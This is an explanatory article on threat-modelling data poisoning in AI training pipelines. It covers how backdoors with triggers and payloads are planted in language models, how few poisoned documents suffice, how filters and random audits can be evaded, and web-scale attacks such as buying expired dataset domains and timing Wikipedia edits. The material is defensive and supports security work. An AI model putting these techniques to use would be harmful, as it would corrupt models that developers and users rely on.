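# Threat modelling for data poisoning and secure coding in generative AI training pipelines

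## How a generative model is built and what data poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Generative models, which produce text, code or images, are obvious targets because developers train them on far more material than any staff could read, much of it written by strangers. A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model's output resembles the data. Because the model's behaviour comes from the data and not from hand-written rules, anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour, at least somewhat. A defender's first job is to find out who can change the data, and these people differ at each stage of the training pipeline, the chain of data, code, machines and people that turns raw data into a released model.

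### From web crawl to released checkpoint

Few developers publish their pipelines in full. Among the few full accounts, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI stage by stage, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models in similar detail. Commercial developers who sell in the European Union must publish at least a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped web data, user data and synthetic data (data that other models or programs generated). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists all five, along with physical texts that the company acquired.

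A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves them. Anthropic ran its own, ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026 to collect material for Claude Opus 5, and also drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The K2 Team also used Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, Ubuntu chat logs, patents and scientific papers. The public supplies the data at this stage, so anyone with a website, a forum account or a code repository has write access. Anthropic notes that owners of blogs and personal sites can publish text that may later reach a model's training data.

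**Text extraction.** Programs convert HTML web pages and PDF papers to plain text. Ettinger and colleagues converted academic PDFs with a tool called olmOCR, used another tool to strip the markup from Wikipedia, and dropped Wikipedia entries of 25 words or fewer. Outsiders have no direct access to these programs, but the programs determine which of an outsider's words are kept. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that contamination may be hidden in a page's text, so a passage that no visitor sees can still enter the corpus, the collection of documents used to train the model.

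**Filtering and deduplication.** For *K2-Horizon*, the team scored 7.75 billion web documents, about 6.75 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with three automatic quality classifiers and used each document's highest score. This helps retain good pages that one classifier scores too low, but it also means that a poisoned page needs a high score from only one of the three. High-scoring pages can also be repeated in the training data. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of web text by quality is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, so a poisoned page in that top band would also appear seven times. Deduplication, which removes copies, makes posting one page a thousand times less effective, but it does much less against a thousand pages with different wording.

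These filters measure quality and repetition, which have little to do with intent. The K2 Team also searched for specific unwanted text. It compared its data with benchmark questions, which would inflate test scores if they appeared in the training data, and removed 88,625 documents. This worked because the team had a copy of every question, though it misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated. Defenders looking for poisoned text usually have no copy of it to compare with their data.

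During cleaning, the developer's engineers and their scripts have write access to the data, and Google treats each cleaning step as another opportunity for tampering. Other organisations also contribute data at this stage. The K2 Team mixed in ready-made public datasets, many of them from the chip maker Nvidia, and trained on roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Two models from other laboratories, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the worked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. The team did not check those solutions against reference answers.

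**Pretraining.** In this first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token. The Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and four of the six K2-Horizon models on 22 trillion. Developers then train the model for a shorter period on better data, a stage they call mid-training. This used 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and about 1.9 trillion for the largest K2-Horizon model. By now the corpus is on the developer's own storage, where outsiders should not be able to alter it, but staff can, as can a thief with their passwords or a malicious program among the training software.

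**Fine-tuning on examples.** Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into a usable assistant or agent, begins by training it on prompts paired with good answers. Contractors write some of these examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but say the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. Stronger models supply much of the rest. The K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two Chinese models, as teachers.

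In **preference training**, someone compares two or more answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the preferred one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through outside data platforms, who select preferences. Users can also contribute, because Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions if they have agreed or pressed a feedback button. Google's primer warns that people may abuse this route by rewarding wrong answers on purpose.

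In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, divides the work between a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. K2-Horizon's largest model attempted tasks in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with a search engine and with simulated users. Anyone who writes the tasks, builds the environments or programs the scoring has write access to this stage.

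Public text can reach the later stages of training through the developer's own task-writing software, even though post-training looks much better protected than the open web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) firmly states that attacks on these stages assume access that ordinary web users lack, but the K2-Horizon pipeline does not quite fit that description. Its developers collected GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and turned them into coding exercises for mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They kept only requests that a project had accepted, which gives some protection, but anyone can start a project and accept their own changes.

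**Evaluation and release.** Developers test snapshots of the model throughout training. Anthropic does most of this testing in-house and also uses outside evaluators. When training ends, the developer either offers the model as a service or publishes checkpoints, which are saved files of its weights. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints. Anyone with credentials for the download page can replace a file, and the damage may spread to other models because developers use published models as starting points or train new models on their outputs.

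### What poisoners try to achieve

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives label flipping as the standard case, in which the attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples. In a generative pipeline, a hired rater who repeatedly marks the worse of two answers as better would do something similar.

A second aim is to change the model's answers on one chosen subject without affecting its other answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports work in which training examples that mentioned chosen content led the model to bring up that content later. A company might publish articles online praising its own product so that an assistant recommends it.

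The third is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the model receives a particular input (the trigger). In a harmless backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted for research, a certain phrase in the prompt made the model switch from English to German. A malicious payload might make the model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse.

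OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, divides poisoning into two categories rather than the three used here. It groups general damage and planted falsehoods as sabotage, because both affect regular inputs, and describes sabotage as relatively easy to detect. That seems right for general damage, which lowers ordinary test scores. It is less convincing for a slanted answer about one product, which a tester will notice only by asking about that product. A backdoor is harder still to detect, because the tester has to find the trigger.

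Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. If the payload is a switch to German, and 90 of 100 prompts containing the trigger phrase produce a German answer, the rate is 90%. Souly and colleagues also report how often the payload appears for prompts without the trigger and for prompts with a similar but different phrase, because a backdoor that activates at random will not stay hidden for long. The attack success rate depends on how many tries each test allows, so researchers need to report that number too. If the payload appears in 10% of single tries, but a test counts as a success when any of ten independent tries works, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

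### Poison rate and poison count

There are two ways to say how much poison a corpus holds. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. The two can give very different impressions of one attack. In the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model that trained on 260 billion tokens:

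250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

This seems a negligible share of the training data, but one person could produce that many documents in a few days, or in an afternoon with a text generator. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, in one case 0.1%. For the same model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If they were right, the threat would shrink as corpora grew, because few attackers could place so much text.

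The count tells a defender roughly how much an attacker has to write. The rate is more useful for judging whether anyone would stumble on the result. The K2 Team recommends reading random samples of the corpus, and found many faults in its own pipeline that way. But if 250 poisoned pages lay among its 7.75 billion web documents, a reader drawing at random would get through some 31 million, on average, for each poisoned one. (Nobody has shown that 250 would suffice in a corpus of that size. Anthropic, which took part in the experiments, says it is unclear how far the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour.)

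### Prompt injection, retrieval poisoning and accidents

Prompt injection is an attack on a finished model. The attacker puts instructions into text the model will read, either directly, by typing them into the prompt, or indirectly, by leaving them in a web page or email. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists training-time poisoning separately from attacks on models in use. Injection does not change the model's weights, and its effect normally ends with the task. A backdoor trigger also arrives in the prompt, but it need not be an instruction. It may be a meaningless string that has no effect on a clean model and works only because training has tied it to the payload. The same malicious page may be used for both injection and poisoning, if an agent reads it and a crawler later collects it for a training corpus.

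Poisoning a retrieval database is closer to data poisoning, and the terminology is unsettled. Many assistants look up documents when a question comes in and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false document in the database will corrupt the answers that draw on it. OWASP counts this as data poisoning because the stored documents influence the model much as training data does. The narrower usage, which reserves the term for data that shapes the model's weights, is practical because the remedies differ. The operator of a poisoned database can stop the harm by deleting the document, but deleting a document from the training corpus does not fix a model that has already learned from it.

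Google describes accidental mislabelling as effectively a form of poisoning. OWASP leaves accidental falsehoods outside the scope of security, which is the more helpful boundary for a defender because accidents and attacks tend to affect training differently. For example, *K2-Horizon* kept synthetic documents that contained mistakes, on the grounds that an error such as 2+2=5 is one bad token among thousands of sound ones, and classed such errors as ordinary label noise. That is reasonable when the mistakes vary, but a poisoner repeats the same "mistake" beside the same trigger or subject in every document, and the model learns it as a pattern. Some accidents are just as regular, such as those caused by a bug in a labelling program, so a defender cannot always tell from the effect alone whether the bad data was planted.

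### Where ordinary software security stops

A training pipeline needs ordinary software security, like any other system. Google's primer assumes that access control, network security and the management of known vulnerabilities are in place before it discusses anything specific to AI. An attacker with one stolen password could edit the stored corpus, and every model later trained on it would learn from the altered data. OWASP adds that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run in the same environment as the training data and the weights, so a malicious library could alter either.

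None of this stops a poisoned document that the crawler collects as designed. Suppose a blogger publishes a post that pairs a rare phrase with bad advice. The blogger owns the site and has broken into nothing. The post is a valid text file with no program in it, so a virus scanner has nothing to find. A checksum, the short fingerprint engineers use to verify a file, will match because it shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed it. The harm arises later, when training turns the pairing into slight adjustments to a great many weights. By then, as OWASP observes, there is no code to review and a person cannot interpret the numbers. Engineers can still test the model, but testers mostly try normal cases. A threat model for the pipeline, the written account of what needs protection and from whom, therefore has to include people who never log in to the developer's systems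 and only publish text where a crawler will find it.

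## How to draw up a threat model of a training pipeline

Security engineers usually build a threat model around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? In practice, a team lists its assets, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, lists the threats to each element of the diagram, ranks them, assigns controls, and then tests and revises the model. According to Microsoft's *Learn about security and privacy by design*, the company's development teams start threat modelling once a product's design has clearly defined security and privacy requirements. For a training pipeline, that point should come before the crawler runs, because dropping a doubtful source from a plan takes far less work than retraining a finished model.

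This section uses the example of an invented company that sells a coding assistant. The company downloads an open-weight coding model (one whose weights are publicly available) and fine-tunes it on code scraped from public repositories, 40,000 examples written by an outside vendor's staff, and feedback from the assistant's users.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would hurt the company. Software teams are used to listing source code, passwords and customer records. OWASP adds training, test and validation data, model parameters and technical documentation. It warns that ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover the development environment, so a team has to add these items itself. Microsoft (2026) says training data and weights should have the same protection as source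 code. This is demanding if taken literally, because a company that requires a colleague's approval for a one-line change to a program would also have to require it for a one-line change to the dataset.

Some assets are easy to overlook. For models that act as agents, OWASP includes reward functions (the scoring programs in reinforcement learning), feedback datasets, system prompts and configuration files, because each shapes the model's behaviour. OWASP also notes that a model consists of several files. Besides the weights, the example company downloads a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a vocabulary file, configuration files and perhaps code for running the model. The company lists these files separately because a change to any of them can change what the model does.

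The next step is a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The example company has five outside parties, namely the code-hosting site, the vendor, the users, the publisher of the base model, and the registry that supplies software packages. It runs five processes: a scraper, a filter, the training job, a test suite and a release service. It keeps five stores, which hold raw code, cleaned code, vendor examples, feedback and checkpoints. Fifteen arrows connect them:

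- Code runs from the hosting site to the scraper, the raw store, the filter, the cleaned store and the training job (five arrows).
- Vendor examples and user feedback each go into a store and from there to the training job (four).
- The base model and the software packages go straight to the training job (two).
- The training job writes to the checkpoint store, which feeds the test suite and the release service, and the release service supplies the users (four).

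A trust boundary is a point where data or code passes from a less trusted party or system to a more trusted one. Five arrows enter the company from outside, so the diagram has at least five boundaries, and there should be more inside. OWASP suggests separate areas for externally obtained data, application development, data engineering, training, and data collected from the live product, each with its own access rights. Application engineers, for example, may need to read the training data but rarely need to change it. The example company draws an internal boundary between the machines that clean strangers' code and those that train the model, so that someone who takes over a cleaning script does not automatically gain access to the weights.

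Diagrams tend to omit external services that engineers use casually. For example, an engineer might upload a checkpoint to a website that converts it to another file format, then download the result. Whoever runs the website could have altered the model while it was outside the company. OWASP counts using a conversion service as crossing a trust boundary, along with merging in small sets of extra weights that other people have trained.

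### Listing threats with STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a memory aid for finding threats. Its six letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. An attacker might publish a model under a name very similar to the real publisher's, or log in with a stolen vendor password and submit examples as if they came from the vendor's staff. Tampering is an unauthorised change to data or code, such as editing the cleaned dataset, swapping a checkpoint or lowering the filter's threshold.

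Repudiation is the denial of an action when there is no record to prove it. In a training pipeline, such records largely determine how much work it takes to clean up poisoned data. If a vendor delivers 40,000 examples in one file without writers' names and the company finds thirty malicious ones, the company cannot tell which other examples came from the same writers, so it must distrust the whole file.

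Information disclosure, or leakage, is a higher risk in a training pipeline than in ordinary software development. Engineers can test ordinary software with invented records, but training needs real data, so the development environment holds a lot of it. A leak can also help a poisoner, because anyone who obtains the filter's settings can check privately whether a poisoned file would pass.

Denial of service makes a system unavailable. In a pipeline, an attacker could overwhelm the scraper with junk, or damage checkpoints so that the company has to restart a run. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that were never granted. A malicious package that the training job imports runs with all of the job's rights. Poisoned data can also give an attacker extra rights after the model is released. In Microsoft's example, an attacker poisons a login system's model so that it accepts a picture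 of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key.

Teams generally do not ask all six questions about everything. Under the chart that Microsoft's engineers popularised, outside parties raise two (spoofing and repudiation), processes raise all six, and stores and arrows raise three each (tampering, disclosure and denial of service). For the example company:

5 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 5 × 3 + 15 × 3 = 100 questions

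A small team can get through a hundred questions in a few days, and many of the answers will be "no" or "we already deal with that".

None of the hundred questions quite covers the most typical case of poisoning. Tampering means an unauthorised change, but programmers who publish bad code in their own repositories and users who click the feedback button are authorised to do so. The team should therefore also ask, at each of the five arrows that come in from outside, what a hostile person could do with only the access the team has given them.

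### Describing the attacker

The threat "a hacker poisons our data" is too vague to help anyone choose a control. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), which systematises research on attackers who work together, describes each attacker in seven parts. The table applies this scheme to a dishonest writer at the example company's vendor.

| Part | What it records | Possible values | The vendor's writer |
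|---|---|---|---|
| Role | The attacker's position in the pipeline | Owner or provider of data; provider of code or of a base model; trainer or owner of the finished model; service provider; client | Data owner |
| Objective | The attack | Poisoning, a backdoor, evasion, theft of the model, several attacks on privacy, discrimination | A backdoor |
| Capability | Whether the attacker departs from the role's normal procedure | Honest but curious, or malicious | Malicious |
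| Optimisation | Whether the attacker adjusts the attack after seeing the model's outputs | Adaptive or non-adaptive | Non-adaptive, since the examples go in before the model exists |
| Interaction | How often the attacker can query the model | Never, once, a fixed number of times, without limit | Never, until the product is on sale |
| Knowledge of the model | What the attacker knows about its design and weights | None, black box, grey box, white box | Close to grey box: the base model is public but the final weights are not |
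| Knowledge of the data | How far the attacker's own data overlaps with the training set | None, no overlap, partial, full | Partial: the writer's own examples |

The description helps to identify suitable controls. This writer has no access to the company's machines, so a record of who wrote each example would help, but better passwords on the training cluster would not. A malicious package maintainer, by contrast, is a code provider who has probably never seen the data, but whose code runs beside it.

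Duddu and colleagues assume by default that attackers know about the defences. This is standard in security, though they complain that machine-learning researchers often treat it as a special case. The example company should therefore choose controls that still work when the vendor's writers know about them, such as random audits. A list of forbidden words stops working once a writer has seen it.

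In the scheme, clients attack only the finished model, by stealing it or extracting private data. But the example company trains on its users' feedback, so every user also supplies data. The scheme can record both roles because each part is a set that can hold several values. A team that gives each person a single role may miss feedback poisoning.

### Two weak attackers at different stages

Two people who seem harmless when assessed separately may be dangerous together. For example, the dishonest writer might plant a backdoor but have no way to get the trigger into the finished model's input at a particular customer. An outsider might be able to add text to that customer's project, for instance by contributing a file to a library the customer uses, but the text would have no effect on a clean model. Together, they can use that text to deliver the trigger and make the assistant write a vulnerability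 into the customer's code.

Poisoning can also make privacy attacks more effective. Many of these attacks depend on how strongly a model has memorised unusual records, or on how differently it treats records that were in its training set. Poisoned data can increase both, so an attacker who can only query the finished model learns more from its answers. Drawing on 28 earlier papers, Duddu and colleagues found that poisoning worsened six later problems, including the reconstruction of training data and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training set). One of the papers they cite concerns corrupted pretrained models that steal data, which threaten any company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on private code.

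They also found one exception. They predicted that poisoning would make it harder to copy a model by querying it, because the copy would fail to learn the rare cases that poison adds. To test this, they put a backdoor triggered by a small white patch in image classifiers, then trained copies on the classifiers' answers. On a dataset with 100 classes, the copy of a clean classifier agreed with it on about 67% of test images, while the copy of a classifier trained on 5% poison agreed with it on only about 40%. This fits the prediction, but the accuracy of the original classifier also dropped from 62% to 34% with poisoning, so the experiment does not cleanly separate difficulty in copying from general damage to the model. It is also not direct evidence about language models.

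The scheme has two limits for a training pipeline. It defines collusion as explicit coordination, but the writer and the outsider need never meet, because a trigger works for anyone who buys it or finds it by chance. It also leaves out pairs in which both attackers act during training, such as a repository owner and a group of users who push the model towards the same insecure behaviour, so a team has to look for such pairs itself. Seven separate threats make 21 possible pairs, which is manageable if the team asks only whether one attacker supplies something the other lacks. Duddu and colleagues use much the same shortcut, which they call a heuristic based on correlations and expert judgement.

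### What MITRE, OWASP and Microsoft add

No team should have to invent every threat from scratch. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The current names for the threats discussed here come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026):

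- Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020)
- AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), with separate entries for hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and agent tools
- Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), which MITRE added in that release

A threat model should record each entry's code as well as its name, because the names change. AML.T0020 used to be called Poison Training Data, and *Poison Training Data*, a page in MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, still has the old name. The older definition covers changes to data and labels. The current one also covers removing samples and manipulating feedback or data collection, so it clearly includes the example company's user feedback.

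Each technique also has a maturity grade. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades Training Data Poisoning as "realized", but the entry covers predictive models such as spam filters as well as generative ones, so the grade does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial language model. MITRE grades the narrower entry for publishing a poisoned dataset as only "demonstrated", and the entries for compromised AI software and compromised models as "realized". The grades are good evidence that an attack is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens.

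ATLAS is weaker on controls. Its entry on sanitising training data recommends detecting and removing poison, then setting a content policy against things like offensive language, which would not address insecure code. OWASP's AI Exchange, the online guide that includes *Development-time threats*, is more useful at this stage. It links each threat to controls and each control to existing standards, and notes where those standards fall short. For example, it recommends having different people write, review and deploy the material that shapes an agent's behaviour, fingerprinting the approved weights and checking them against that fingerprint before deployment, and monitoring data for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

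Microsoft's contribution concerns organisation more than technique. Its Security Development Lifecycle is the set of practices that its engineers follow when they build software, and in February 2026 Microsoft announced an extension for AI with six areas. Threat modelling and model publishing bear most directly on a training pipeline. The others are monitoring, protection of AI memory, identity and permissions for agents, and safe shutdown. The announcement is short on procedure and promises practical guidance in the following months. Its best advice is that security staff should build threat models together with engineers and test the controls on real workloads, since requirements that arrive as a checklist tend to get mechanical compliance. (The American standards agency NIST covers similar ground in SP 800-218A, its secure-development practices for generative AI.)

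It makes sense to use ATLAS to check the list of threats, the OWASP AI Exchange to choose controls, and a process like Microsoft's lifecycle to make sure that someone does the work.

### Ranking the threats and assigning controls

A team ranks threats by likelihood and effect. Likelihood is the chance that someone tries the attack within a year and gets past existing protections. Three levels are enough, provided the team writes down a reason for each rating. Some teams score both factors from 1 to 5 and multiply them, but this adds very little because the scores are not measurements. A threat that scores 4 × 3 is not really twice as serious as one that scores 3 × 2.

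The team can reduce a threat with a control, remove it by dropping the data source or component, pass part of the cost to someone else through a contract or insurance, or accept it. Whatever it decides, one named person should be responsible. Data controls in particular are easily left without an owner, because security staff think the data belongs to the machine-learning team, which considers poisoning a security problem.

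The finished table for the example company might look like this, with the most urgent threats at the top. The ratings are judgements about an invented company, and another team could reasonably disagree with them.

| Entry point | Attacker | Effect | Likelihood and reason | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages that the training job imports | A package's maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's password | Malicious code reads or alters the data and weights | High: the job imports many packages, and attackers have already compromised AI software this way | Install fixed versions from an internal copy; cut the training machines off from the internet | Head of platform security |
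| User feedback | A customer with many accounts | The model drifts towards insecure code on one subject | High: accounts are cheap, and every user can send feedback | Limit each account's influence; hold feedback for 30 days before training; compare the model with a fixed baseline | Product manager |
| Scraped repositories | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | The model suggests insecure code whenever a chosen library appears | Medium: publishing is free, but the attacker cannot be sure the company will take the repository | Limit each owner's share of the data; require a long public history; scan for known flaws | Data engineering lead |
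| Vendor examples | One of the vendor's writers | A backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code | Medium: few people have access and the vendor knows who they are, but 40,000 examples is a small set, so each one counts | Record the writer of every example; audit 400 at random; run and scan the code | Vendor manager |
| Base model | Its publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password | A backdoor in the weights, or altered instructions in an accompanying file | Low: the publisher is well known, and many other users examine the same files | Fix the version; check every file's fingerprint; read the configuration; test before fine-tuning | Machine-learning lead |
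| Cleaned code in storage | An employee, or a thief with an employee's password | Poison that enters after the filter has run | Low: only four accounts can change the store | Require a second person's approval; check fingerprints when training starts | Infrastructure lead |
| Vendor examples and a customer's project | A writer who plants a trigger, and an outsider who places it in the project | The assistant writes a vulnerability into one customer's code | Low: it takes two people, or one with both kinds of access | The vendor controls above; human review of changes to security-critical code | Head of product security |
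| Checkpoint awaiting release | A thief with release credentials | Customers receive a model that nobody tested | Low: few people hold the credentials, and the wait is short | Sign the tested checkpoint and refuse to release any other | Release manager |

The base-model row includes altered instructions, a technique that MITRE added to its catalogue in July 2026 and grades as demonstrated. A downloaded model often comes with a template that arranges the user's text before the model receives it. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights, so testing the weights alone would not reveal them.

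A team should also work out how much each control can catch. Take the audit of vendor examples. If a writer has planted 250 poisoned examples among the 40,000, a random sample of 400 will contain 2.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 250 ÷ 40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

If the writer plants only 20, the chance that the audit misses them all rises to about 82%. The audit is therefore a decent defence only against an attacker who plants many examples. That holds even if the auditors recognise every poisoned example they read, which is optimistic when the poison is a subtle bug. The company has reason to run automatic scans over all 40,000 examples and to record who wrote each one, so that if it finds a poisoned example it can check the rest of that writer's work.

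### Testing and revising the model

The team then checks whether the controls work, for example by planting harmless poison. A tester uses the vendor's normal upload channel to submit examples that teach the model to answer in German when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then waits to see whether anyone notices. If nobody does, the team learns that it was too optimistic in that row of the table. It should run this exercise on a model that it will not release, and keep an exact list of the planted examples so that it can remove them afterwards.

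Checks that compare each batch of data only with the previous one can miss slow-drip poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's guide, describes this as small corruptions that arrive over a long period, with no single change large enough to trigger a review. Feedback data is especially exposed because it comes in continuously. Comparing each batch with a fixed baseline, the remedy in the table, eventually makes the accumulated drift visible.

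The threat model goes out of date whenever the pipeline changes, so a new data source, vendor or base model should prompt a revision. An incident at another company or a new ATLAS release should also prompt one. The July 2026 release would have given the example company reason to check the prompt template and the wider definition of data poisoning.

### Doubts about the method

One objection is that the likelihoods are close to guesswork. Insurers can estimate the risk of burglary from decades of claims, but nobody has comparable records for poisoned models, partly because the victims of a successful backdoor don't notice it. A rating of "medium" in the table is therefore based only on a reason that somebody found persuasive.

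Defenders of the method reply that a team needs the order of the threats more than their probabilities, and that people can challenge and correct a written reason but not an unspoken hunch. They can add that the rating often makes no difference to the decision. The example company should keep a record of its vendor's writers whether the threat is low or high, because doing so takes little effort. This argument is persuasive for controls that are easy to adopt, but it does not help with those that require a real sacrifice. If the company is considering giving up scraped repositories altogether, which would harm its product, it needs to know how likely poisoning is, and the threat model cannot provide that estimate.

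The other objection is that engineers designed STRIDE for software whose behaviour is written in code. They can follow a tampered input through an ordinary program and see what it does, but they cannot do this with a model's weights. Microsoft, where STRIDE originated, now says that traditional threat models fail to account for data poisoning, and that AI systems remove the separate trust zones that its older practices relied on.

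STRIDE works well for finding where an attacker could enter a training pipeline, but poorly for estimating the damage. OWASP says an existing security management process can handle AI development as long as the organisation includes the relevant assets and threats, and this common view seems mostly right for training pipelines. Microsoft's point about dissolving boundaries applies better to a running assistant, which mixes instructions, documents and tool outputs in one prompt, than to a pipeline, where data still moves between machines as files and an engineer can say who is able to write to each one. The common view fails at the training job, after which a team cannot deduce the effect of a poisoned file from the diagram. The entries in the "effect" column are therefore hypotheses that only experiments can confirm.

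### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some developers will have a legal duty to do part of this work. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning" in the Act) or pretrained components used in training ("model poisoning"). The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which a developer would struggle to show without something like the table above, although the article does not prescribe STRIDE or any other method.

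The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant would not normally qualify. But a customer who used the example company's model to build a recruitment system would have to deal with the risk of a poisoned pretrained component, and would probably ask the company for evidence.

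The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

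## How poisoned text gets into a web-scale corpus

The example company rated scraped repositories as only a medium threat, partly because an attacker cannot be sure that the company will take a given file. Any corpus gathered from the web has some of this protection. Anyone can publish a poisoned page, but it can affect a model only if a crawler fetches it and the filters keep it. Most research on poisoning skips this stage and assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined this stage and found two ways for an outsider to know in advance what a dataset would include.

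### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, a public dataset for models that connect pictures with text, contains about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and users must download the pictures from the original sites. Those sites can change after the list is published. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it see different content.

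At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. Older datasets are the most exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day the COYO-700M dataset was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting image addresses, and some of the domains collected early had expired before the release.

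Buying a dataset's expired domains helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To find out whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request for a picture with an error message, and looked for visitors whose requests matched a full download. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) for each target. The model they trained on this copy gave six of ten target pictures the wrong label the team had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter that relies on this kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

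The team also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one domain where both the owner and the pictures had changed, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

### Wikipedia just before its snapshot

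Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. That program took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually use public records to estimate, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a particular article. An attacker could then edit the article shortly before that time, which the team calls frontrunning, and have a fair chance of getting the edit into the snapshot before volunteers undid it.

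"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The estimate was made without editing any articles, by combining predictions of when a snapshot would capture each article with 18 months of edit history, which showed how long bad edits tend to last. The figure is better understood as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, so nobody could realistically try every article, but an attacker who cared about one subject could try the same few articles repeatedly. Of 35 smaller editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, largely because their snapshots were more predictable.

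### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, now come with a SHA-256 checksum for each image. The team also added a checksum test to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But LAION-400M's checksums are optional, and three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had none. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the team reports no change to the snapshot procedure.

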